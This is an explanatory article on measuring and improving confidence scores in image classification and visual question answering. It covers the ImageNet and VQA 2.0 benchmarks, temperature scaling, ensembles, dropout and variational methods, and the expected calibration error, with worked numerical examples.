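# Measuring uncertainty in image classification and visual question answering: calibration, accuracy and abstention on ImageNet and VQA 2.0

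## ImageNet, VQA 2.0 and a model's confidence

Image classification is the task of naming what a photograph shows, choosing from a fixed list. In visual question answering (VQA), a computer model receives a photograph and a question about it in ordinary language, such as "What color is the hydrant?", and gives a short answer. Models for both tasks attach a score to the answer, usually between 0 and 1, and it would be useful if that score could be read as the chance that the answer is right. A blind person who asks a phone what is written on a bottle often cannot check the reply, but with a trustworthy score, the software could withhold doubtful answers. Researchers study how far these scores can be trusted and how to improve them.

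Much of this work uses two large public benchmarks, ImageNet for classification and VQA 2.0 for question answering. *Contextual Dropout* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), for example, tests one method of estimating uncertainty on both. ImageNet accepts one right answer per image, while VQA 2.0 keeps ten human answers to every question, which often differ.

### ImageNet

The ImageNet benchmark comes from a yearly competition that began in 2010. It is part of a larger collection, also called ImageNet, which sorts more than 14 million images under the nouns of WordNet, a database of English words. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that the version in use since 2012 has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images (50 per class) and 100,000 test images. The organisers published the labels for the training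 and validation images but not for the test images. Each image has one label. Some classes are broad and others very narrow, including 120 breeds of dog.

The organisers collected images by entering each class name into several search engines, in several languages. They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to confirm that each picture showed the class, but did not ask them what else was in it. A photograph of a desk with a keyboard, a phone and a mouse can therefore carry the single label "computer mouse".

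Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images by hand and found five errors, or about 0.3%. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) had seven trained annotators relabel all 50,000 validation images. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and that a third of the images contained objects of more than one class. Part of the difference in error rates presumably comes from the revised class definitions used in the relabelling. The 12% figure is also open to dispute. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) compared the relabelling with an earlier one and found that the two agree on whether a label is right for 86% of images.

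Wrong labels are also more common among the images that models get wrong. Guo ran 66 classifiers on the validation set and found 1,892 images for which no classifier's answer matched the label. Among those with a clear verdict, 61% had a wrong label. In a study of confidence, a correct answer with a score of 0.99 counts as a very confident error if the label is wrong.

### VQA 2.0

*VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) introduced the first VQA dataset. Its photographs come from COCO, a Microsoft collection of everyday scenes with many objects. Workers tried to write questions about each photograph that would stump a "smart robot" but that any person could answer from the picture. Each photograph got three questions, and ten other workers answered each question. Ten answers are needed because people describe the same thing differently, for example as "white", "tan" or "off-white". An answer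 that only a few of the ten gave earns partial credit. Nearly 90% of the answers are a single word. About 38% of the questions are answered with yes or no and 12% with a number, and the rest are classed as "other".

Models could do well on this first version without looking at the images. People wrote their questions with the photograph in front of them, so they asked about a clock tower when the photograph showed one. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) found that "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is", and that answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" scored 87%.

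To make it harder for a model to guess answers from the question alone, VQA 2.0 set out to give each question a second photograph with a different answer. A worker saw the question, its answer and 24 photographs similar to the original, and picked one for which the question still made sense but the answer changed. Ten new workers then answered the question for the new photograph. The answers had to be balanced for each question, because a model trained on data balanced only overall could still have learned that "Is there a clock" goes with "yes" (98% of the time) and "Is the man standing" with "no" (69%). The balance is only partial, because workers found no suitable photograph among the 24 for 22% of the original questions, and for about 9% of the questions the most common new answer was the same as the old one.

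VQA 2.0 has about 443,000 image-question pairs for training, 214,000 for validation and 453,000 for testing. A model trained on the original VQA data and given only the question scored 48.2% on the original validation questions and 41.4% on those in VQA 2.0. The winner of the 2016 VQA challenge, which also used the image, fell from 60.4% to 54.2%.

The rebalancing also changed what a confidence score can mean. On the old data, a model could answer "yes" without looking at the image, assign that answer a confidence of 0.87, and be right about 87% of the time. Where the pairing worked, the same "yes" is right for one photograph and wrong for its partner, so a model that ignores the image could justify a confidence of only about 0.5.

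### From logits to confidence

A neural network for classification ends in one number per possible answer. These raw scores, the logits, can have any size and sign, and a higher logit means a stronger preference for that answer. To turn them into probabilities, the softmax function takes the exponential of every logit and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

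Here z_k is the logit of answer k and K the number of answers. The outputs lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. That fits ImageNet, where one of the 1,000 labels counts as right and the others count as wrong. The sigmoid function instead treats each logit on its own:

σ(z_k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z_k))

Sigmoid outputs need not sum to anything in particular, so several answers can score high together, or none. Suppose a network considers three answers to a question about the colour of a wall:

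| Answer | Logit | Softmax | Sigmoid | Logit lowered by 3 | Softmax | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| white | 2 | 0.67 | 0.88 | −1 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| tan | 1 | 0.24 | 0.73 | −2 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| grey | 0 | 0.09 | 0.50 | −3 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so lowering every logit by 3 does not change its outputs. The same shift lowers every sigmoid output, and low outputs for all the options can mean "none of these".

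VQA can be treated as classification even though people may answer in any words they like, because the same short answers recur so often that a list covers most of them. Teney, Anderson and colleagues (2017), in *Tips and Tricks for Visual Question Answering*, kept every correct answer that occurs more than eight times in the training data, which left 3,129. Their network, which won the 2017 VQA challenge, merges the question and the image into one vector and computes a logit for each answer on the list. Wieczorek, Daun and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction*, still treat VQA as a choice among 3,129 answers and call this standard practice.

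For about 7% of the training questions, none of the 3,129 candidate answers is correct. Teney and colleagues kept these questions and trained the network to push every score towards zero, which sigmoid outputs allow. Replacing sigmoid with softmax lowered their model's accuracy from 63.2% to 60.5%. The change of function may not explain the whole drop, because the softmax version was trained on a single answer per question and the sigmoid version on all the answers the annotators had written.

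Most of this literature defines a model's confidence as its highest output. In the table above, that is 0.67 for "white" under softmax and 0.88 under sigmoid. *Reliable Visual Question Answering* (Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues, 2022) uses the common name MaxProb for this measure. MaxProb is easy to compute, but it isn't guaranteed to match the probability that the answer is right, and the table shows that the same logits can give two different confidences. Whitehead and colleagues point out that synonyms also cause problems. If softmax gives 0.45 to "couch" and 0.45 to "sofa", the confidence is only 0.45, although the two answers mean the same thing and have a combined probability of 0.90.

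### Why researchers divide the validation set

Anyone can measure a model's accuracy on the hidden VQA test questions by uploading its answers to an evaluation server. Agrawal and colleagues divided the test set into four parts. Test-dev is for debugging and allows unlimited submissions, while test-standard is for the figures that papers report. Scores on test-challenge decide the yearly competition. The organisers never publish scores on test-reserve, which they use to detect methods that have adapted too closely to test-standard.

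None of this helps with measuring uncertainty, because researchers need the labels to check a confidence score against whether each answer was right. So they divide the public validation questions. Whitehead and colleagues split the 214,000 questions into three sets: 86,000 to validate their VQA models and train additional components that estimate confidence, 22,000 to validate those components, and 106,000 for the final evaluation only. The separation matters because a threshold or correction fitted to certain questions will usually look better on those questions than on new ones. ImageNet's test labels are also hidden, so researchers commonly use its 50,000 validation images as the test set. To tune a confidence score, they have to set some of those images aside or hold back training images.

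The division makes VQA accuracies look lower than on the public leaderboard. CLIP-ViL, the most accurate model Whitehead and colleagues tested, scores 74.2% on test-standard but 70.0% on their 106,000 questions. One likely reason is that competitors often add the validation questions to their training data, as Teney and colleagues did. Whitehead and colleagues could not do this because they needed those questions for evaluation.

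### Four questions about an answer and its score

Papers on uncertainty often speak of "better" confidence without saying better at what. There are at least four things to ask.

- Is the answer right? The photograph shows a bus and the model's answer is "bus". The confidence plays no part in this. It is a matter of accuracy.
- Does confidence match frequency? Take 100 answers with confidence 0.8. If 80 of them are right, the model is well calibrated at that level; if only 60 are, it is overconfident.
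- Does confidence rank right answers above wrong ones? A model gives 0.4 to a right answer and 0.3 to a wrong one. Both numbers may be poor estimates, yet a threshold of 0.35 keeps the right answer and drops the wrong one.
- Is the whole predicted distribution good? Two classifiers look at a sidewinder, and both answer "horned viper", a very similar snake, with confidence 0.6. One of them gives "sidewinder" 0.39, the other 0.001. Answer and confidence are identical, but the former classifier came much closer to the truth.

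A model can be calibrated even if its confidence doesn't separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Wieczorek and colleagues show this with a model that is right on a fixed percentage of examples and always has exactly that confidence. If the percentage is 70%, then on 1,000 questions the model gives 700 right answers and 300 wrong ones, each with confidence 0.70, so it is perfectly calibrated. But its confidence is useless for deciding when it should abstain, because a threshold of 0.70 or less lets all 300 errors through and any higher threshold rejects every answer.

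A second model is also right 700 times in 1,000. It gives half of its answers a confidence of 0.96, and 480 of those 500 are right. It gives the other half 0.44, and 220 of those are right. This model is as accurate and as well calibrated as the first, but a user who accepts only the answers with the higher confidence faces an error rate of 4% instead of 30%. Halving all its scores, to 0.48 and 0.22, would make the model badly calibrated without changing how it ranks its answers.

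Low confidence can also have different causes, which a single confidence score does not distinguish. Sometimes the data are ambiguous, as when a wall could pass for white or tan, or a photograph does not show enough to tell one snake from another. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty, and more training examples will not remove it. In other cases the image shows the answer clearly but the model has learned too little to find it, perhaps because its training data included few such images. This is epistemic uncertainty, which more data can reduce. One way to represent it is to learn a distribution over the network's weights instead of a single value for each, so that uncertainty about the weights carries over to the answer. Fan and colleagues note that their own method, which randomly varies parts of the network according to the input, captures only aleatoric uncertainty.

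### How accurate the best models are

Models on ImageNet are usually compared by top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the model's highest-scoring class matches the label. *MAPS* (2026) lists 76.1% for ResNet-50, an older standard network, and 84.1% for the newer ConvNeXt-Base. *ViT-5* (2026) reports 86.0% for a transformer trained from scratch on ImageNet alone. Training on much larger image collections raises accuracy further. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports 89.3% for a network trained this way, with only a linear layer fitted to ImageNet. This is a record for that procedure, but other methods may score higher.

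Accuracy has little room to rise above that. If 11 or 12% of the labels are wrong, a classifier that always named something really in the picture could match at most about 89% of them. The best models have reached that level, and probably match some labels by reproducing labelling mistakes. Measured by top-5 error, where any of five guesses may match the label, the competition's winners had passed human performance by 2015. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives winning error rates of 28.2% for 2010, 3.57% for 2015 and 2.25% for 2017, against roughly 5% for a trained person.

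On VQA 2.0, Wieczorek and colleagues measured an accuracy of about 79% for the large version of BEiT-3, which they describe as near the state of the art as of October 2025. They used a held-out part of the validation set, so leaderboard figures may well be several points higher. Human accuracy in the original study by Agrawal and colleagues was 83.3%, with nearly 96% on yes/no questions and about 73% on "other" questions, where exact word matching penalises synonyms. That figure comes from the older, unbalanced questions, and it is an unreliable benchmark in any case. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied the conditions under which people saw the images. Human accuracy changed by as much as 24 percentage points, and whether a given model beat people depended partly on the conditions.

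## Methods that change a model's confidence, and methods that also change its answers

Some methods for improving confidence scores change only the scores and not the model's answers. Others change the computation that produces the answers, so the model may change its label for a photograph from "horned viper" to "sidewinder". This matters when comparing methods, because an improvement on a measure of uncertainty must come from better probabilities if the answers stay the same, but may come partly from higher accuracy if they change.

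### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T, the temperature, before applying the softmax:

q_k = exp(z_k / T) / (exp(z_1 / T) + … + exp(z_K / T))

A temperature above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, and a temperature below 1 pushes them apart. For the wall with logits of 2 for "white", 1 for "tan" and 0 for "grey", the confidence in "white" falls from 0.67 to 0.51 at T = 2 and rises to 0.87 at T = 0.5. "White" remains the top answer because dividing the logits by a positive number doesn't change their order.

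Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, fitted the temperature after training, without changing the network's weights. They ran the network once on held-out images with known labels, stored the logits, and searched for the temperature T that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood, which is low when the true labels receive high probability. On ImageNet they used 25,000 of the validation images for this and kept the other 25,000 for testing. The search takes about ten steps and a fraction of a second.

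Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that the negative log-likelihood is a convex function of 1/T. This makes the search for the best temperature easy, because it can't get stuck in a false minimum. At the best temperature, the average logit of the true labels equals the average logit expected if the labels were drawn from the model's own probabilities. In an overconfident model, the true labels' average logit is below this expected average, and the fit raises T until the two are equal.

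The fit fails if the model gets every held-out example right. The negative log-likelihood then keeps falling as T approaches zero, and every confidence goes to 1. With a small held-out set this can happen by luck, so Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding temperatures below 1 or adding a little smoothing.

Many VQA models use sigmoid outputs. Dividing their logits by a temperature T also preserves the order of the answers, but when T is above 1 it pulls every output towards 0.5. This increases the confidence of answers that scored below 0.5. If the highest logit is −1, for example, raising T from 1 to 2 increases the confidence from 0.27 to 0.38.

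### Corrections that differ from class to class

Temperature scaling uses the same temperature for every class, while vector scaling gives each class k its own multiplier w_k and offset b_k, so its logit z_k becomes w_k z_k + b_k. This can change the model's answer. If the offset for "tan" is 1.5 and nothing else changes, its logit rises from 1 to 2.5 and exceeds the logit of 2 for "white".

On ImageNet, vector scaling fits 2,000 parameters. Guo and colleagues found that the multipliers were nearly equal, so the result was close to using a single temperature. DenseNet-161's error rate fell from 22.57% to 22.54%, and ResNet-152's rose from 22.31% to 22.56%. More answers may have changed than the error rates reflect, because newly correct answers offset newly wrong ones.

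Matrix scaling makes each new logit a weighted sum of all the old ones, plus an offset. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, this means fitting about a million parameters, and the fit failed to converge.

Mattei and Loureiro show that temperature scaling is the only method in this family that never changes the top answer. The top answer stays the same for all possible logits only if the matrix multiplies every logit by the same positive number and adds the same amount to each. The added amount doesn't affect the softmax output, so the result is temperature scaling. A more flexible method that never changes the top answer must therefore be nonlinear. One option is a small network that sets a temperature for each image. Another is to average the same prediction at several temperatures. Each version ranks the classes in the same order, so their average does too.

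Histogram binning works on probabilities instead of logits. For the class "sidewinder", it sorts the held-out images into bins by the probability that the model gave to "sidewinder". It then replaces each probability with the share of images in that bin whose label is "sidewinder". After doing this for every class, it takes the class with the highest corrected value as the answer and divides that value by the sum of the corrected values for all classes to get the confidence. Isotonic regression is similar, but it chooses the bin boundaries from the data and never gives a higher original probability a lower corrected value.

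That requirement preserves the order of images within a class, but the order of classes within an image can still change because every class has its own correction. Suppose the model gives an image a score of 0.50 for "sidewinder" and 0.45 for "horned viper". If "sidewinder" was the right label for 40% of images with "sidewinder" scores near 0.50, and "horned viper" was right for 55% of images with "horned viper" scores near 0.45, the correction changes the answer to "horned viper".

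In experiments by Guo and colleagues, isotonic regression raised DenseNet-161's error on ImageNet from 22.57% to 23.2%, and histogram binning raised it to 48.32%. This is probably because there are only about 25 held-out images per class, and because all scores in the same bin become identical, which erases differences that the model had got right. Neither method would reduce accuracy if it corrected only the confidence in the top answer, based on whether that answer was right or wrong.

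### Averaging several networks

A deep ensemble consists of several networks that someone has trained independently on the same task, usually from different random starting weights. To answer a question, one runs all of them and averages their probabilities. Suppose two networks look at the same wall:

| | white | tan | grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| First network | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Second network | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
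| Average | 0.325 | 0.525 | 0.15 |

The first network answers "white", but the ensemble answers "tan". Averaging therefore corrects the first network's answer if the label is "tan" and introduces an error if the label is "white". The second network also answers "tan", so averaging changes only its confidence.

The ensemble's confidence of 0.525 is lower than either network's. An ensemble's confidence is at most the mean of its members' confidences, here 0.575, and equals that mean only if all members have the same top answer. Disagreement therefore lowers the ensemble's confidence even when each network's confidence is high.

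Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, describe a wide range of methods with one formula:

p(y | x) ≈ (1/K) · [p(y | x, θ_1) + … + p(y | x, θ_K)]

Here x is the input, y is an answer, and θ_1 to θ_K are K different settings of the network's weights. In a deep ensemble, each setting comes from a separate training run. The dropout and variational methods described below need less computation because they get the settings by making random changes to one trained network.

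When temperature scaling is combined with averaging, it is certain to preserve the ensemble's answers only if it is applied after the averaging. Suppose one network gives "white" a probability of 0.988 and two others give "tan" 0.80, with no third option. Averaging gives "tan" 0.54, and applying T = 2 to that average lowers the confidence but keeps the answer. Applying T = 2 to each network first reduces the 0.988 to 0.90 and the 0.80 to 0.67. Averaging then gives "white" 0.52, so the ensemble's answer changes.

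### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout began as a way to stop networks from memorising their training data. In each training step, it switches off a random selection of the network's units by multiplying their outputs by a mask of zeros and ones. Another version multiplies the outputs by random numbers centred on 1. Ordinary predictions don't use a random mask. The network runs the input through once, in a single forward pass, and multiplies each unit's output by the average value of its mask.

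Monte Carlo dropout leaves dropout on at test time. It runs the same input through the network K times, with new masks each time, and averages the resulting probabilities. Each set of masks gives the network slightly different weights, so the procedure can be seen as a rough form of Bayesian inference, which averages over all the weights that are plausible given the training data.

Monte Carlo dropout averages a model's outputs over many masks, which gives a different result from one pass with the average mask. Suppose an answer has a logit of −1 when a certain unit is off and 3 when it is on, and that the unit is on half the time. The sigmoid outputs are 0.27 and 0.95, which average 0.61. One pass with the average mask gives a logit of 1 and an output of 0.73. Because the difference between the two results varies from answer to answer, Monte Carlo dropout can change the top answer as well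 as the confidence.

Monte Carlo dropout needs no special training if the network already uses dropout. But the results depend heavily on the dropout rates, which practitioners usually set by trial and error. Some methods learn a rate for each layer, but that rate is the same for every input, whether the photograph is clear or blurred.

### Contextual dropout

Fan and colleagues let the dropout rates depend on the input. They attach a small network to a layer of the main one. In a convolutional layer, which produces many filtered versions of the image called channels, it works as follows:

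1. Average each channel over all positions in the image, which leaves one number per channel.
2. Feed these numbers through two small layers, the first of which narrows them down by a factor of 8 to 16.
3. Apply the sigmoid function to the results, which gives each channel a probability of staying on.
4. Draw a random mask from these probabilities and multiply the channels by it.

The small network reuses features that the main network has already computed, so it adds little memory or computation. The next layer receives the masked output, so its rates depend on the earlier masks. In attention layers, which weigh the parts of an input against one another, the method sets one rate for each attention head, a unit that computes its own weights.

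Training maximises a variational objective, which for an input x with label y and a mask z is

E[log p(y | x, z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The first term rewards masks under which the network gives the true label a high probability. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a penalty that grows as q, the mask distribution chosen for this input, moves away from p, a simple distribution shared by all inputs. Without the penalty, the small network could learn to remove the randomness, because noise usually makes the training labels harder to predict.

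Fan and colleagues tested masks of zeros and ones (the Bernoulli version) and masks of random numbers around 1 (the Gaussian version). In both, a single pass with the average mask gives a quick answer, and K passes with random masks give the estimate of uncertainty. In the Gaussian version, the average mask is always 1, whatever the input, so the small network's learned rates have no effect on a single pass. In the Bernoulli version, the rates still affect a single pass, because a channel with a low chance of staying on gets less weight.

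### Variational learning with IVON

Dropout gets its distribution over weights indirectly, from the masks. Variational learning trains one directly. In the usual version, each weight has a Gaussian distribution with a mean m and a standard deviation σ, and training adjusts both. The quantity to minimise is

λ · E[average loss] + KL(q ‖ p)

The expectation is over weights drawn from the learned distribution q, p is a distribution fixed in advance, and λ is usually the number of training examples.

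For years this worked poorly on large networks. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, made it practical with an optimiser called IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton). An optimiser is the procedure that adjusts the weights during training, and the usual choice for large networks is AdamW. A training step with IVON goes like this:

1. Draw a value θ for every weight from its Gaussian.
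2. Compute the gradient g of the loss at these values, on a small batch of examples. It shows how the loss would change with each weight.
3. Estimate how sharply the loss curves in each weight, as g · (θ − m) / σ².
4. Add the estimate to a running average h, with a correction that keeps h positive.
5. Move each mean m against a running average of the gradient, in smaller steps where h is large. A small pull towards zero, with strength δ, keeps the weights from growing too large.
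6. Set σ = 1 / √(λ(h + δ)).

The last step sets the width of each weight's Gaussian by how sharply the loss curves. The Gaussian is narrow if a small change in the weight would raise the loss a lot, and wide if the loss is nearly flat, because many values would then do about as well. Quadrupling h + δ halves the standard deviation.

Training with IVON takes about as much computation as training with AdamW, because nearly all of it goes into computing the gradient, which both methods require. An earlier method of this kind took twice as much because it needed each example's squared gradient. IVON needs more tuning than AdamW, and Wieczorek and colleagues, who used it for VQA, had to adjust the learning rate and the starting value of h together.

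A network trained this way can make predictions in two ways. One uses the mean network, which sets every weight to its mean and takes one pass. The other draws several complete sets of weights and averages their predictions, as in Monte Carlo dropout. Either way, the answers can differ from those of a conventionally trained model. Training with IVON produces different weights from training with AdamW, so even the mean network is a different model, and sampling then changes some of the mean network's answers.

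Wieczorek and colleagues also use the variation between samples to adjust the confidence. They keep the answer with the highest average probability and subtract from that average the standard deviation of the answer's probability across the samples. If the two predictions for the wall came from two samples, "tan" would have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.60, with an average of 0.525 and a standard deviation of 0.106, so its confidence would drop to 0.42. Like temperature scaling, the subtraction cannot change the answer chosen by averaging.

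### Variance propagation

Drawing dozens of sets of weights is slow, so variance propagation estimates the result of that sampling in a single pass. Each layer receives a mean and a variance for each of its usual inputs, and passes means and variances on to the next layer.

For a linear layer, which multiplies its inputs x by weights w and adds a bias b, the rule is simple. Writing m for means and v for variances, and summing over the inputs, each output y has

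m_y = Σ m_w m_x + m_b

v_y = Σ [(v_w + m_w²) v_x + v_w m_x²] + v_b

The second line follows from the variance of a product of two independent quantities. For example, a single weight with mean 2 and variance 0.25, an input with mean 3 and variance 1, and no bias give an output with mean 6 and variance 6.5. The uncertain input contributes 4 of this variance, the uncertain weight contributes 2.25, and the product of their variances contributes 0.25. In the first layer, the input is the image, which has no variance, so all the uncertainty comes from the weights.

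The rule assumes that the inputs to a layer vary independently, which is false because they all depend on the same earlier weights. But storing the covariances of a transformer, the type of network behind most recent models, would take a thousand to a hundred thousand times as much memory as an ordinary pass, according to Wieczorek, de Andrade and colleagues (2026) in *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning*.

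Between the linear layers are nonlinear functions, for which no such simple rule exists. Li, Klasson and colleagues (2024), in *Streamlining Prediction in Bayesian Deep Learning*, linearise them. They replace the function g by its tangent at the mean of the input, which gives

m_y = g(m_x) and v_y = g′(m_x)² · v_x

The variance of the input has no effect on the mean of the output. The same is true of the linear layers and of the normalisation layers, which rescale values inside the network and which this method also linearises. The means therefore pass through the network exactly as they would in the mean network, even though the method also propagates variances.

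The method combines the two only at the end, when it converts the uncertain logits to probabilities. This step can change the answer. Suppose one answer has a logit of 1.2 with variance 4, and another has a logit of 1.0 with no variance. The mean network ranks the first answer higher, with a sigmoid output of 0.77 against 0.73. Averaging over the uncertainty lowers the 0.77 to about 0.68, which puts the second answer ahead. Such changes seem to be rare in practice, since the method's accuracy on ImageNet was the same as the mean network's to one decimal place.

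Linearisation also loses information. ReLU, a common nonlinear function, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. For an input with mean −0.5 and variance 1, linearisation gives an output mean and variance of 0, because the tangent at −0.5 is flat. But if the input is Gaussian, it is positive about 31% of the time, and the true output has a mean of 0.20 and a variance of 0.17.

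Calibrated Variance Propagation (CVP), the method of Wieczorek and colleagues, uses these more accurate values. For ReLU and several other functions, formulas give the mean and variance of the output for a Gaussian input, exactly in some cases and approximately in others. CVP also changes the rule for normalisation layers, which divide numbers by their spread. The linearised rule uses only the spread of the means, but CVP adds the average variance to the squared spread, so greater uncertainty makes the normalised values smaller. With both changes, the means depend on the variances from early in the network, so they differ from the mean network's values long before the final layer.

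The approximation's errors build up from layer to layer, so CVP multiplies the variances at certain layers by factors fitted on held-out data, again by minimising the negative log-likelihood. Wieczorek and colleagues compare this to temperature scaling, which acts on the finished logits and cannot reorder them. Fitting CVP's factors, however, can change the top answer, because they act inside the network, where changing a variance shifts the means in later layers.

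### The cost of each method

The cost at test time is easiest to count in forward passes per answer.

| Method | Can the top answer change? | Preparation | Forward passes per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | No | Fit one number | 1 |
| Vector scaling | Yes | Fit two numbers per class | 1 |
| Histogram binning or isotonic regression by class | Yes | Fit one correction per class | 1 |
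| Deep ensemble of N networks | Yes | Train N networks | N |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Yes | Train once, with dropout | K |
| Contextual dropout | Yes | Train once, with small added networks | K, or 1 with the average mask |
| IVON, mean network | Yes, compared with AdamW | Train once, at about AdamW's cost | 1 |
| IVON, sampled | Yes | The same | K |
| Linearised variance propagation | Only at the output | Fit one factor | 1, taking 2 to 2.6 times as long |
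| CVP | Yes | Fit one factor for each of several layers | 1, taking 2 to 3 times as long |

Wieczorek and colleagues used K = 64 passes for VQA and found no significant improvement with more. Using very few passes can give lower accuracy than a single pass through the mean network. In the CVP experiments on ImageNet, averaging over two sets of weights drawn from an IVON model gave an accuracy of 76.4%, compared with 77.2% for the mean network. Each draw adds noise to the weights, and two draws are too few to average it out.

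Deep ensembles, by contrast, take a lot of computation to train but need few passes per prediction. Ashukha and colleagues found that most other averaging methods need dozens of passes to match an ensemble of a few independently trained networks. For a model that answers millions of questions, the computation saved on passes may outweigh the extra training. For the largest models, the extra training is often impractical, and Wieczorek and colleagues limited their VQA ensembles to three networks because of the computation required. An ensemble also has to store N sets of weights, while variance propagation roughly doubles the memory of an ordinary pass.

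## Calibration and how its error is estimated

A model is calibrated when its probabilities match the frequency of the outcomes they predict. ImageNet classifiers output 1,000 probabilities for each image, so researchers have to decide which of these should match. They commonly use three definitions.

### Full, class-wise and top-answer calibration

Let f(X) be the list of probabilities that a model gives for an input X, f_k(X) the probability of class k, and Y the true label.

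- Full calibration requires P(Y = k | f(X) = q) = q_k for every class k and every list q. Among all images that receive the same list of probabilities, each class must be the label exactly as often as predicted.
- Class-wise calibration requires P(Y = k | f_k(X) = p) = p for every k and p. If the model gives "sidewinder" a probability of 0.3 on 1,000 images, about 300 of them must carry that label, whatever the other probabilities were.
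- Top-answer calibration requires P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p for every p. It ignores every probability except the highest.

Full calibration implies the other two, but a model can satisfy both of those without being fully calibrated. Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating model calibration in classification*, give an example with three classes, here the colours of a wall. The model makes each of six predictions equally often:

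| White: predicted, true | Tan: predicted, true | Grey: predicted, true |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.6 |
| 0.1, 0 | 0.6, 0.7 | 0.3, 0.3 |
| 0.3, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.6 |
| 0.3, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.1 |
| 0.6, 0.7 | 0.1, 0 | 0.3, 0.3 |
| 0.6, 0.5 | 0.3, 0.4 | 0.1, 0.1 |

The model gives "white" a probability of 0.1 in the first two rows. The wall is white 20% of the time in the first and never in the second, so the average matches the predicted 10%. The same holds for every colour and every probability. The top answer always has confidence 0.6 and is right 60% of the time overall. But anyone who relied on the whole list in the second row would plan for a 10% chance of a white wall when the wall there is never white.

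This matters when an unlikely answer has serious consequences. Vaicenavicius and colleagues imagine two classifiers in a self-driving car that both report "no creature" with confidence 0.9. One assigns the remaining 0.1 to "person" and the other to "animal", and the car may need to drive differently in each case. A test of top-answer calibration treats the two predictions as identical.

With 1,000 classes, nobody can check full calibration directly, because that would take many images with nearly the same 1,000 predicted probabilities. Data for estimating class-wise calibration is also scarce. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) points out that only 25 of 25,000 ImageNet images carry any given label. Averaging the class-wise gaps over all classes doesn't help much either. Across classes, the mean predicted probability and the mean label frequency are both 0.001,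 so the average gap cannot exceed 0.002 however bad the model is.

Top-answer calibration requires only one fact about each image, which is whether the model's answer was right. A model with 80% accuracy gives 20,000 right answers and 5,000 wrong ones on the same 25,000 images. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) calls this the most common form of calibration, and it is what "calibration" usually means in ImageNet papers.

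### Expected calibration error

The expected calibration error (ECE) is meant to be the average gap between a model's confidence and the true chance that its answer is right. That chance is unknown, and few answers share exactly the same confidence. Researchers therefore sort the answers into bins of similar confidence and compare averages:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here N is the number of answers, n_b the number in bin b, acc(b) the share of those that are right, and conf(b) their average confidence. A common choice is 15 bins of equal width between 0 and 1. Suppose a model gives ten answers:

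| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.06 |

The ECE is 0.14 + 0.06 = 0.20. The model is overconfident in the first group and underconfident in the second, but the ECE does not show this. A reliability diagram does, because it plots the accuracy of each bin against its average confidence.

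If all ten answers fall into one bin, their average confidence is 0.78 and their accuracy is 0.70. The ECE drops to 0.08, even though the model and its answers have not changed, because the overconfidence of 0.14 and the underconfidence of 0.06 partly cancel within the wide bin.

Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, proved that with unlimited data, binning can lower the measured calibration error but not raise it. They also showed that for any set of bins and any model with continuous outputs, some pattern of right and wrong answers gives a binned error of zero and a true error of at least 0.49.

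They then looked for hidden error in a real model, a VGG16 network with 64.3% accuracy on ImageNet. They used 20,000 validation images to recalibrate it with Platt scaling, 5,000 to set the bin boundaries, and the remaining 25,000 to measure the error. Platt scaling fits a multiplier and an offset to a score before applying the sigmoid. The error seemed to be about 0.02 with 15 bins, but was at least twice that with finer bins.

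These figures are root-mean-square gaps, meaning the square root of the average squared gap across bins. Kumar and colleagues report the same pattern for the ECE. The experiment's VGG16 results are now of historical interest, but many later papers still use 15 bins.

### Why small samples inflate the error

Narrower bins hide less miscalibration, but each contains fewer answers, so its measured accuracy differs more from the true rate by chance. ECE counts every such difference as calibration error, whether the measured accuracy is too high or too low. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) treats this sampling error and the canceling of opposite gaps within a bin as separate faults of the binned estimate.

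If the model in the ten-answer example were perfectly calibrated, each answer at 0.9 would have a 90% chance of being right and each at 0.6 a 60% chance. The measured ECE still could not be zero, because that would require exactly 5.4 of the six answers at 0.9 to be right. Averaged over all possible outcomes, the measured ECE is about 0.15, although the true error is zero. With 1,000 answers in the same proportions, the average falls to about 0.014, and with 25,000 to about 0.003.

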